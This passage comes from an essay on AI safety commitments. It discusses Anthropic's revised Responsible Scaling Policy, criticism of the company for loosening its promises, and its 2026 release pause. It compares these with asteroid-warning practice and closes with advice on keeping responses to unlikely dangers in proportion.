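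This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but every developer can use it, and if they all wait for one another, nobody will stop. Anthropic could also have reasoned this way in 2023. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the company could have made its promise conditional from the start, and that its staff had never described it that way. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders think the company broke its word, and that some now consider such promises worthless. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out in the company's favour that it lowered none of its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk.

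Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase comes from the story of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them sing. A company that expects commercial pressure to affect its judgement has the same reason to limit its own choices, but those limits won't protect it if it can remove them itself.

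Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the April version made it clearer that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The company also replaced some firm commitments with public goals that it grades itself on. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one of these goals in October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system that looks for ways around its safeguards.

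On 30 November Anthropic used its freedom to pause by putting off the release of its newest model, and it might extend the delay in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the aim was to let safety measures keep up with development. So a company can hold back without a binding promise. But this pause delayed a release, whereas the 2023 pledge covered training, and without a fixed rule outsiders can't predict when Anthropic will pause again. The cost of the delay is also hard to judge, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news.

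The asteroid network's promise was easier to keep because three centres calculated the probability separately and sending a notice cost almost nothing. An AI company could copy some of this by letting outsiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and by promising only what it can afford to do alone. More expensive responses probably need laws that also bind its competitors. Amodei (2026) proposes principles for such laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

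### Keeping the response in proportion

Someone who hears a new warning can start by asking what the smallest useful step would be. The Spaceguard report recommended telescopes, while Teller wanted to practise bombing an asteroid before anyone had found one on course to hit the Earth. An advocate who will accept only a drastic step should be able to explain why a smaller one would fail. Sometimes there is a good explanation, as with an epidemic that doubles every few days.

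One way to guard against being taken in is to set a spending limit before hearing the argument. A foundation might reserve 2 per cent of its budget for unlikely dangers and make the proposals compete for it. A persuasive speaker could then draw money away from other proposals of this kind, but not from a hospital. The limit is arbitrary and would be far too low for a danger that turned out to be real, so the foundation should be willing to raise it. It should do so in response to evidence that people outside the project have checked, not because the speaker has described an even larger disaster.

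Another useful check is how people responded when earlier evidence went against them. The asteroid network withdrew its warning within a week of the peak, and the biologists' rules became looser as experimental results came in. Paul Ehrlich, by contrast, moved his predicted famines to a later decade. Doubters should face the same test. If someone says they will worry about AI when it can do a particular thing, then names something harder once it can, AI's inability to do the first thing was not the real reason for their doubt.

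Finally, one can take a danger seriously without putting it first. Chapman spent years trying to get officials to listen to him about asteroids. He thought a better search was worth the money, but he opposed keeping rockets ready on the launch pad. He also believed that disease, accidents and war deserved more urgent attention.
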